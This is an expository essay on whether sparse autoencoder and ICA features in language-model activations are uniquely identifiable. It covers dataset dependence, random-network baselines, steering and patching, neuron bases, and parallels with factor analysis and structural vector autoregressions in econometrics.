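Suppose a network represents "German" and "legal" along two perpendicular directions. In one corpus, the German texts are exactly the contracts, so the activations in this plane are (1, 1) for contracts and (0, 0) for everything else. An SAE needs only the atom (0.71, 0.71), which gives contracts an L1 penalty of 1.41, while two separate atoms would give 2. Now suppose the same network is run on another corpus, which contains German novels and English contracts but no German contracts. The activations are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE trained on them learns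 the two directions separately.

Whether a search for heavy tails finds a feature also depends on how often the feature occurs. The search would find a feature in a corpus where it is rare and miss it in one where it is present half the time.

This is compatible with features being real. If the activations are a mixture x = As, new text changes the distribution of s but may leave A unchanged. Different columns of A would then be recovered from two corpora, and any column recovered from both should be the same.

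### Different text, same network

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used 400 million tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other used the same number of tokens from chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 atoms and the same settings. The researchers tested how well each SAE could reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones.

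It took more than 32 atoms from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single atom from the chat SAE. The closest Pile atom seemed to respond to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, while the closest chat atom responded at the end of harmful requests. When Kissane and colleagues removed the chat atom's direction from the activations, the model refused slightly less often than when they removed the refusal direction.

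They also trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The text mattered more than the network in this test, but the chat model was trained from the base model, and two unrelated networks might differ more. Each combination had only one SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs can differ even when only the seed changes. Still, chat data gave better reconstructions with both networks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

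Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile to get one of the SAE's 32,768 atoms. If so, a larger SAE might find the refusal direction when trained on either corpus, and the result would not count against a single underlying matrix A. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a different problem, with features that an SAE had already learned. Gemma 2 features for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently to new datasets.

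Optimality conditions can reveal a dependence on the data without a second SAE. Dorrell found that an SAE for GPT-2 small violated these conditions on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code, but not on English Wikipedia. Violations also became more common when the SAE was applied to layers further from the one it was trained on.

Many of the violating pairs had become nested. For example, one sparse feature responded to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it was active much more widely, including every time a certain grammatical feature was active. These atoms are not even a local optimum on French, so an ideal dictionary trained on French would have to change them. The L1 objective depends on which features occur together, so the corpora favour different directions for the same atoms, rather than only revealing different columns of one matrix.

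### Networks with random weights

One can also keep the text and replace the trained network with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible-looking explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. The standard analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

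A random network can pass on structure from its input. If the input vectors are a sparse mixture As, a random matrix W turns them into (WA)s. The sources s are unchanged, so they are just as sparse and independent. An SAE can therefore find features of the text in a network that was not trained on text.

A random network can also create axes. Suppose its inputs are independent standard Gaussians, which have no preferred axes, and it applies a random rotation followed by a ReLU. The rotated variables are still independent Gaussians. The ReLU keeps them independent but makes them non-Gaussian, each with an excess kurtosis of 2.4, so by Comon's theorem the data identify one axis for each neuron. These axes are real properties of the layer, but they are not evidence of anything it has learned.

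A high interpretability score for a trained network therefore means little unless a random network scores much lower. Checking whether the same features reappear after retraining may be a better test, since it distinguished the trained GPT-2 from a random one in work by Gerasimov and colleagues.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

A trained network can also pass on structure that it doesn't use. Suppose one coordinate of an activation counts the positive words in a review, another counts the negative words, and the two counts are independent and non-Gaussian. ICA correctly returns the two counts as the sources, but every later layer uses only their difference, which lies along an axis at 45 degrees to both.

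*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of how the network computes its output. It argues that a method applied to one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations.

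In one of the essay's examples, a network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four atoms will learn one for each coloured shape, because each input then needs one active atom instead of two. Separate atoms are sparser when three features are active in each of two groups, because there are then six active features but nine active combinations. Even then, the network might be using the combinations. The essay argues that sparsity determines which description the SAE learns, regardless of which one the later layers use.

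In another example, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one direction of their ten-dimensional activation. Nothing in the activations distinguishes this direction, but a reader of the essay pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations always lies along it, so PCA on the gradients finds it. The authors agreed that gradients contain information that activations lack.

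Other readers thought the title too strong. One argued that people mainly want concepts they can understand, and that it hardly matters whether an SAE finds "red" or finds "red square" and "red circle", since the effects of those two combine to give the effect of "red". The authors answered that the same defence would work for the network's raw coordinates, which also contain all the information, just broken down differently. The reader's point seems good enough for someone who wants to monitor a model, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the SAE has found the network's own basis.

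Using several layers does not necessarily solve the problem either. If a layer only rotates a curve, a dictionary trained to predict the layer's output from its input will still cut the curve into pieces that the network does not use. The authors concede that they have no conclusive argument, and their examples are hypothetical. Experiments are needed to determine how much unused structure real activations contain.

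### What interventions can show

Seeing the output change when a feature is changed doesn't single out that feature's axis. In the review example, raising the count of positive words changes the output, but so does lowering the count of negative words, or moving in any other direction that changes the difference between the two counts. If a later layer reads the activation along w, adding a vector v changes the reading by w·v, so almost any v will change the output if it is scaled up enough.

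*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found something like this. Different kinds of refusal and non-compliance had different directions in activation space, but steering along any of them had a similar effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more often, even when the request was harmless.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector to steer a model on four tasks, each at a different strength. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one. Neither result should be possible if a direction stands for one concept and the distance along it for the concept's strength. The results show that a direction's success at steering a task is weak evidence that it represents that task. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these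 effects, the results don't show that the directions a network normally uses behave this way.

Patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input, seems a more careful intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that it can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose a coordinate p is 2 in sentences about France and 0 in others, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate, q, is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a sentence about France, where (p, q) = (2, 0), into one about something else, where (p, q) = (0, 0), gives (1, 1). The change in q changes the output, so the direction appears to carry the concept, even though p has no effect in normal use and q never varies.

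Interventions are more informative when they compare parts of a direction, as Chanin and colleagues did to find out which part of the "short" atom the model used.

Because matrices can absorb a rotation, axes matter mainly where the network does something nonlinear, above all at its neurons.

### Neurons as axes

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that could account for a behaviour. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "the parents are". They kept the activations of the chosen neurons and set every other neuron to its average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly.

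Arora and colleagues repeated the test on the coordinates of the same layers' outputs, after the matrix that sends the neurons' activations to the residual stream. These circuits needed about 100 times as many units as the circuits made of neurons. Later layers receive only the outputs, so both sets of coordinates describe the same contribution to the computation, and the difference in circuit size must come largely from the axes. Neurons did about as well as atoms of SAEs trained on the outputs, but only after the researchers adopted a better way of estimating each unit's effect.

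Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with large effects, and these fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that other researchers had found in a different model using transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate what a layer computes. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's answer from the capital to the state. The match with the transcoder groups is striking, but they chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to look for.

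In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks most of the remaining mixtures develop when a neuron that detects one concept comes to detect neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata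 calls this a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If a random rotation of the activations gave roughly Gaussian coordinates, the largest 7.8 per cent of them would carry only 38 per cent of the squared length, and zeroing the rest would probably raise the loss much more. The small rise in loss therefore suggests that neurons are special axes, and not just that there are many of them.

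The result looks weaker in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to keep on each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, counting a block of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched raised the share from 7.8 to about 18 per cent.

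inneratom-ai also found that part of the apparent cleanness comes from the data. Expert neurons look very selective on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead. Much of the selectivity there comes from sorting the inputs. The check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

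Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. So the number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on whether we look at its inputs or its output, and an SAE trained on activations has no access to what the neuron adds to the output.

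*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Since many directions can steer a model, this is stronger evidence that neurons are useful than that they are the right axes.

### Do the statistical and computational axes agree?

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Apart from the token's initial vector and the attention layers' outputs, the stream is therefore exactly a linear mixture x = As, where s contains the neurons' activations and the columns of A are their output vectors, which we can read from the weights. We know these sources, unlike the hidden causes of text, so we can ask whether an SAE trained on the stream could recover them.

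In a large model it probably can't. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. Its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes requires that the number of active sources be at most half that, or 2,688. A single layer exceeds this limit. Many of these neurons may contribute very little, but they still count because the theorem is for exact reconstruction.

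In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) similarly expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons can be good axes for the computation while the stream still needs a dictionary. Each atom of that dictionary would more likely correspond to a group of neurons than to a single one, as the transcoder features did in the Dallas example.

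We cannot tell from the weights alone which axes the network uses. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that two features which never interact on real text can have a large weight between them because they share the stream's limited dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. Separating them from useful connections requires running the network on some set of inputs, so an account of its computation also depends on the choice of text.

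That choice matters most when the inputs are unusual. In response to the work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations outside the training data. Axes that describe a network well on ordinary text could be the wrong ones in those situations, as the French and code examples show for SAEs.

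## Precedents in factor analysis and econometrics

Psychologists and economists both explain many measured variables by a few unobserved causes. Psychologists began arguing in the 1930s about whether axes chosen by rotation correspond to anything real, and economists have had a similar argument since at least 1950. Some researchers in both fields eventually used non-Gaussianity to determine the axes.

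### One intelligence or several

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a single general factor, g. Louis Thurstone thought that there were several separate abilities. Suppose that two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.65 with each other, as do two mathematical tests, while a verbal and a mathematical test have a correlation of 0.33. Two uncorrelated factors, plus noise specific to each test, can reproduce these numbers. But the loadings, which are the entries of the mixing matrix, could be either of the following pairs:

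| | General | Verbal minus maths | Verbal | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Maths tests | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees. Thurstone preferred the rotation with the most loadings at or near zero, which he called simple structure. This rule favours the second pair. He reported that the idea met with a "storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1956, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits equally well.

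Thurstone also allowed axes that are not perpendicular. In the example, each test can load 0.81 on its own ability and exactly zero on the other if the two abilities correlate at 0.51. But a general factor underlying both abilities could explain that correlation, so g returns, as Thurstone came to accept.

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. Gould argued that if rotating the factors can eliminate g without worsening the fit, factor analysis cannot show that g exists. He made the same complaint about Thurstone's primary mental abilities. The argument is correct if we have only correlations, but the full distribution of the data may contain more information.

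### What Varimax recovers

Thurstone plotted the factors two at a time, looked for points concentrated in "radial streaks", and rotated the axes by hand to line up with them. In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced this with Varimax, a formula that chooses the perpendicular rotation that maximises the variance of the squared entries within each factor. For principal components, this is the same as maximising the sum of fourth powers. Psychologists were therefore using a contrast function much like kurtosis decades before ICA was named.

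*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) proves that PCA followed by Varimax recovers independent factors, up to order and sign, if each has positive excess kurtosis. It also proves that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has positive excess kurtosis, if its fourth moment is finite. Looking for zeros was therefore an informal check of the theorem's condition. Rohe and Zeng applied the method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words each contained. The principal components showed Thurstone's streaks, and Varimax aligned them with the axes. Thurstone had also described the case in which this fails, where the points fill a circle evenly and the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

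The theorem shows that rotations aren't always arbitrary, but it doesn't settle the dispute over g. Varimax gives the worst possible score to a general factor that affects every test equally, because that factor's squared loadings have no variance. It therefore tends to split g into separate abilities, which the theorem justifies only if the independence assumption holds.

The axes can also depend on which data are sparse. Thurstone wanted zeros in the loadings, so the relevant sample is the set of tests, which a psychologist chose. Adding tests that need both verbal and mathematical ability would fill in the space between the streaks. Rohe and Zeng's model has one set of factors for the rows of the data (people, say) and another for the columns (tests), each with its own rotation. The matrix connecting the two sets need not be diagonal, so the axes found from people's scores need not match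 those found from the loadings. The difference between sparse scores and sparse loadings resembles that between a sparse code and a sparse mixing matrix.

*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives conditions under which Varimax works or fails when the factors become more numerous or more nearly Gaussian as the data grow. For an activation space with thousands of features, the case with a growing number of factors is more relevant than one with eight.

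### Structural and reduced form

Economists call a model structural if each equation describes how one part of the economy behaves. Solving the equations for the observed variables gives the reduced form. Let p and q be the price and quantity of some good, measured from their averages, and suppose that buyers and sellers behave as follows:

demand: q = −p + d
supply: q = p + s

Here d and s are unobserved shocks to buyers and sellers. The reduced form is

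p = (d − s)/2
q = (d + s)/2

If d and s are uncorrelated with variance 2, then p and q are uncorrelated with variance 1. But we would get the same variances and covariance if sellers brought a quantity to market that did not depend on the price, and buyers paid a price that did not depend on the quantity. If the government taxed sellers by 1 per unit, the price would rise by 0.5 and the quantity would fall by 0.5 in the first market, but neither would change in the second.

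In 1950 Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl gave a general account of this problem, calling structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the observed variables. That year Reiersøl also showed that when two variables are measured with Gaussian errors, the slope of the line relating their true values is identifiable unless those values are Gaussian. In *Identification of a Triangular Two Equation System Without Instruments*, Lewbel, Schennach and Zhang (2020) study a model in which one variable affects another and an unobserved variable affects both. They similarly find that the model is identifiable without outside information unless the unobserved variable is Gaussian.

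### Structural vector autoregressions

To study monetary policy or the oil market, macroeconomists often use a vector autoregression, which predicts n variables from their own recent values:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

The prediction errors uₜ are called innovations. A structural vector autoregression adds the assumption that uₜ = Bεₜ, where the structural shocks ε are uncorrelated with variance one. Regression gives the matrices A₁ to Aₚ and the covariance of u, which equals B times its transpose, BB′. As with the microphones, this leaves n(n − 1)/2 angles free, which is one for price and quantity and six for a model with four variables.

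Economists have traditionally used theory to fix these angles. They may assume that one variable does not respond to some shock within the month, which sets an entry of B to zero, or that a shock has no long-run effect on output. A weaker approach restricts only the signs of the responses: a demand shock should move price and quantity in the same direction, and a supply shock should move them in opposite directions. In the example, the true demand shock points at 45 degrees to the price axis, but every angle between 0 and 90 degrees satisfies the sign restrictions.

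In 2017 two groups (Markku Lanne, Mika Meitz and Pentti Saikkonen; Christian Gouriéroux, Alain Monfort and Jean-Paul Renne) used ICA instead, assuming that the shocks are independent and at most one is Gaussian. In the example, ICA gives the pair of axes at 45 and 135 degrees, but doesn't identify which is demand. We can use the sign restrictions to identify it, though we could not have used them to find the angle.

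In 2003, Roberto Rigobon proposed using changes in variance to identify B. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the innovations in two periods, the columns of B are the eigenvectors of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹. The earlier example in which the first speaker's volume changed used this method, which requires each shock's variance to change by a different factor.

With a third period, we can also test the assumptions. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the two microphone recordings in some period and c their covariance. For the mixing matrix in that example, every period must satisfy

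14c = 8v₁ + 3v₂

however loudly each person talks, as long as the voices stay uncorrelated. The first two periods determine the coefficients. If a third period violates the equation, then either the mixing changed or the voices were correlated. Economists call such an extra constraint an overidentifying restriction.

### A causal order that names the sources

LiNGAM, which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, stands for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. Each observed variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a shock of its own. The shocks are independent and non-Gaussian, and no variable is a cause of itself, even indirectly. For example, let

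x₁ = e₁
x₂ = 2x₁ + e₂

Then e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = −2x₁ + x₂, so the unmixing matrix has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1). ICA might return these rows in the wrong order and with arbitrary scales, say (−4, 2) and (−3, 0). But each shock must enter its own variable's equation, so the diagonal cannot contain a zero and (−3, 0) must come first. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then recovers (1, 0) and (−2, 1).

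Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that with Gaussian shocks, a model in which x₂ causes x₁ would fit the same data equally well. Non-Gaussianity therefore identifies the direction of the effect. The assumption that there are no cycles then matches each source to an observed variable that already has a name. LiNGAM is unsuitable for the supply and demand example, because price and quantity affect each other. It would also be of little use for naming features in the residual stream, because the coordinates there have no meanings that could be used to name the sources.

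### Shared volatility, weak identification and labels

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian (2022), in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, object that independence is a much stronger assumption than it seems. In a crisis such as the Covid-19 recession, many shocks become larger at once. Suppose that

ε₁ = τζ₁
ε₂ = τζ₂

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are independent and τ is a volatility that both shocks share. As in the earlier model of sources with a common strength, the shocks are uncorrelated but dependent. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are standard Gaussians, the shocks are spherical, like the Student t, and ICA returns an arbitrary rotation. Rigobon's method fails too, because both variances change by the same factor. The traditional restrictions still work, since they require only uncorrelated shocks.

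Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that even if structural shocks are independent by definition, ICA also requires them to enter the model additively. Here ζ₁, ζ₂ and τ are independent, but τ multiplies ζ₁ and ζ₂.

Independence can be tested, because the squares of independent shocks are uncorrelated. *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments* uses this fact to build a test in its online appendix. The test rejects independence in some versions of a standard model of US monetary policy, but not in all.

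Their second objection is weak identification, which arises when sources are nearly Gaussian and the sample is small. Fifty years of monthly data give 600 observations, so a measured kurtosis has a standard error of about 0.2 even under ideal conditions. Hoesch, Lee and Mesters (2024), in *Locally robust inference for non-Gaussian SVAR models*, show that the usual confidence intervals are misleading when shocks are close to Gaussian, and propose a method that stays valid. They applied it to two published models. In a model of the oil market, non-Gaussianity gave a finite range for how much supply responds to price. In a model of the labour market, earlier methods had given narrow ranges for how supply and demand respond to wages, but the robust method did not.

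Neural networks provide far more data, but superposition can make the distribution of activations along a feature's direction so nearly Gaussian that even a million activations are too few to identify that direction, as in the earlier calculation with 100,000 features.

Economists still have to decide whether an identified shock is a supply shock or a demand shock, usually by looking at how the variables respond to it. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, where they say it takes "a modicum of economic reasoning".

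### Replies and recent work

Third moments can still identify the shocks when shared volatility makes fourth moments unusable. If τ is independent of ζ₁ and ζ₂, then E[ε₁²ε₂] = E[τ³]E[ζ₁²]E[ζ₂], which is zero because ζ₂ has mean zero. *Identifying Structural Vector Autoregressions via Non-Gaussianity of Potentially Dependent Structural Shocks* (Lanne, Liu and Luoto, 2024) proves that uncorrelated shocks are identified if all such mixed third moments are zero and at most one shock has no skewness. This answers the objection for skewed shocks, but not for symmetric ones such as those built from the Gaussian ζ₁ and ζ₂ above.

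*Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions* (2025) goes further and allows the shocks to be correlated, provided that their mixed cumulants of some higher order are zero. (Cumulants are combinations of moments, and those above the second order are zero for Gaussians.) Nested concepts such as "animal" and "dog" generally fail this condition too, because "dog" is never present without "animal".

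*A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) instead applies nonlinear ICA to macroeconomics, where Montiel Olea and colleagues had noted its absence. Like the nonlinear theorems described earlier, the method requires an observed outside variable that changes the shocks' distributions.

Economists often test whether each innovation is Gaussian, and treat the model as identified if none is. In *Two Gaussians, Too Many*, Junare (2026) points out that this test can't reveal two Gaussian shocks. If a single heavy-tailed shock reaches all three variables in a model, all three innovations are non-Gaussian, even if the other two shocks are Gaussian and can be rotated freely. Junare proposes refitting the model to many simulated or resampled data sets. If B is identified, its estimates follow a bell curve in large samples. In simulations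 with two Gaussian shocks, the estimates for the corresponding columns had two peaks. Likewise, non-Gaussian coordinates in a network's activations don't show that every source is non-Gaussian.

When only some shocks are identified, *A Spectral Framework for Non-Gaussian SVARs* (Guay and Stevanovic, 2026) keeps the columns for those shocks and uses economic restrictions to determine the rest.

Doan Nguyen and Bucciol (2026), in *Persistence is not Independence*, examine whether a repeatable answer is evidence that the assumptions hold. They applied LiNGAM to the yearly gross profit, revenue, research spending and employment of 60 firms, the only ones out of 11,945 with suitable data. For each firm, they checked whether the strongest estimated effect persisted when they resampled the data, and whether the estimated shocks passed a test of independence:

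| | Effect persisted | Effect did not persist |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the independence test | 9 | 20 |
| Failed the independence test | 11 | 20 |

More than half of the persistent effects therefore came from firms whose shocks failed the test. Doan Nguyen and Bucciol call this combination dangerous because a stable result looks trustworthy. Passing the test is also weak evidence of independence, because the typical firm had about 45 usable observations, and in simulations with 50 the test detected a moderate dependence only 18 per cent of the time.

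However, failing the test doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, heavy-tailed shocks are dependent because they share a volatility, but with unlimited data the method still recovers the true effect as long as its size is below 2. The true axes can still be distinguished because the shocks are not spherical. The same may be true of dependent features in a neural network.

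### What economists ask for beyond identification

Economists who use these methods usually want further evidence that the shocks are the ones they had in mind. One source is overidentifying restrictions, such as the equation for the third period. Non-Gaussianity can provide these too, because once it has fixed B, any further restriction from economic theory can be tested. In *Statistically identified structural VAR model with potentially skewed and fat-tailed errors*, Anttonen, Lanne and Luoto tested restrictions that other economists had drawn from historical accounts of US monetary policy and found that the data supported them. For a neural network, a comparable test would be to estimate the feature directions from two collections of text and check whether they also fit the activations from a third.

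Another source is an instrument, an outside variable m that is correlated with one shock and no others. If that shock is ε₁ and b₁ is the first column of B, then

E[mu] = B E[mε] = b₁E[mε₁]

so the covariances of m with the innovations give the direction of b₁, without any assumption about non-Gaussianity. In the microphone example, a video of the first speaker's lips could serve as m, and its covariances with the recordings would be proportional to (3, 2). But if the video were also a fifth as strongly correlated with the second voice, they would be proportional to (3.2, 2.8), which is the wrong direction.

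Interpretability researchers already use a similar method. If m is 1 for one class of text and 0 for another, its covariance with the activations is proportional to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The refusal direction described earlier is such a difference, so it is an instrumental estimate of a feature. The estimate is valid only if no feature other than refusal differs on average between harmful and harmless requests. This seems unlikely, since harmful requests also contain more words about weapons and crime.

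Good instruments are also hard to find in economics. *Beyond Validity* (2026) therefore combines instruments with economic restrictions to narrow down the possible matrices B rather than find a single one. Lanne and colleagues use non-Gaussianity to check the instrument. If the statistics have already identified the shocks, one can see whether the instrument is correlated with only one of them. In their model of the oil market, an existing measure of production disruptions helped them decide which shock was oil supply, although it was too weakly correlated with that shock to be a good instrument. One could check a label for text in the same way, by measuring its correlation with every ICA component.

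The most demanding requirement is that a structural relation should still hold after an intervention elsewhere in the system. In the market example, a tax on sellers changes the supply equation, but buyers should respond to the price as before. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that many estimated relations would not hold after a policy change, because people change their behaviour in response. Economists can seldom run the experiment, but interpretability researchers can change only one part of a network and measure the result as often as they like. They could therefore test whether a feature's effect on later layers stays as predicted when other features change.

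## Is it circular to assume a sparse model?

Under the uniqueness theorems, the data determine the mixing directions up to order, sign and length if the activations are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources, or of sources that are sparse and varied enough. The theorems don't prove that a network's activations are such a mixture, so citing them as proof that SAE features are real assumes the point in dispute. Training an SAE doesn't prove it either, because an SAE returns a dictionary whatever data it is trained on. Dorrell warns that SAE results partly reflect how the network behaves and partly "the assumptions baked into our tools".

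Defenders of real features accept this much. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a new uniqueness theorem but note that it does not establish that atomic features exist. They add that one could even treat such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise.

### A unique, repeatable and wrong basis

If two independent sources are each uniform with variance one, the whitened data fill a square whose sides are parallel to the true axes. The excess kurtosis is −1.2 along the true axes and −0.6 along the diagonals, so a method that maximizes kurtosis returns the diagonals, and each component it finds is an equal blend of the two sources. This happens from every random seed, and more data make the result more certain.

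Sparse dictionary learning also favors the diagonals over the true axes. With two atoms of length one and perfect reconstruction, the average L1 penalty is 1.73 for atoms along the true axes and 1.63, the lowest possible, for atoms along the diagonals. The penalty is lower on the diagonals because a corner of the square needs only one large coefficient there, compared with two on the true axes.

Comon's theorem still holds here because the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. Maximising the absolute value of the kurtosis would find the true axes. The error comes from the contrast function's extra assumption that sources have heavy tails, which the theorem does not require.

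Forré works out when this kind of error occurs in a common family of ICA algorithms, which adjust the unmixing matrix step by step using a nonlinear function of the current source estimates. Each combination of function and source distribution has a number, ζ. With the functions below, the true axes attract the algorithm if the product of the two sources' ζ values is above one and repel it if the product is below one.

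| Source | ζ with tanh | ζ with a cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.76 | 1.67 |

With tanh, the usual choice for heavy-tailed sources, two uniform sources give a product of 0.58. The algorithm then moves away from the true axes even if it starts almost exactly on them. *Blind Source Separation* (2016) describes an algorithm that failed in this way. It could not separate sources with negative excess kurtosis, which signals in digital communications usually have, because its nonlinearity did not suit them.

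Two methods that favour sparsity can also pick out different axes. In one of Forré's examples, a source is almost always +1 or −1, but five times in a million it is +100 or −100. Its excess kurtosis is about 451, so kurtosis is highest along the true axes. But ζ with tanh is only 0.46, so tanh does not select those axes, and an L1 penalty is also lower along the diagonals. The results differ because kurtosis depends mainly on the rare large values, while tanh and the L1 penalty depend mainly on the ordinary ones.

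Some features could have distributions that don't suit a sparse method. A feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength has negative excess kurtosis if it is present in between 21 and 79 per cent of cases. Dorrell discusses SAE atoms in Gemma 2 that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens and come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The pairs disappear if the SAE may use negative coefficients. Dorrell proves that when data vary along a single line, an optimal SAE with non-negative coefficients uses one atom if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite atoms otherwise. In the second case, whether the variable counts as one feature or two therefore depends on whether the researcher allows negative coefficients.

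### What the assumption leaves to the data

A realist can answer that the assumption concerns only the form of the distribution. Assuming sparsity does not fix any direction, just as assuming that a planet's orbit is an ellipse does not fix its size or tilt. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has about three million entries, while the researcher chooses only a few numbers, such as the number of atoms and how many may be active. The assumption can also be tested, because a unique dictionary ought to have effects that we can look for.

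Peng and colleagues develop this reply furthest. They assume that there are M atoms, that at most K are active at once, and that very different sparse codes produce points that are far apart. If every set of K atoms occurs with enough variety, no rival dictionary of this kind can reconstruct the data exactly with fewer than K active atoms. A rival with fewer than M atoms in total must sometimes use at least 2K atoms at once.

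They also prove what an SAE with too few atoms should find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms. An SAE with m atoms, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss must contain a close match for every atom with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones, and SAEs trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both. The proof requires, among other things, that no two atoms always occur together.

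Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70 per cent of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms. The shared percentage for principal components had a median of 1 per cent and a maximum of 15 per cent.

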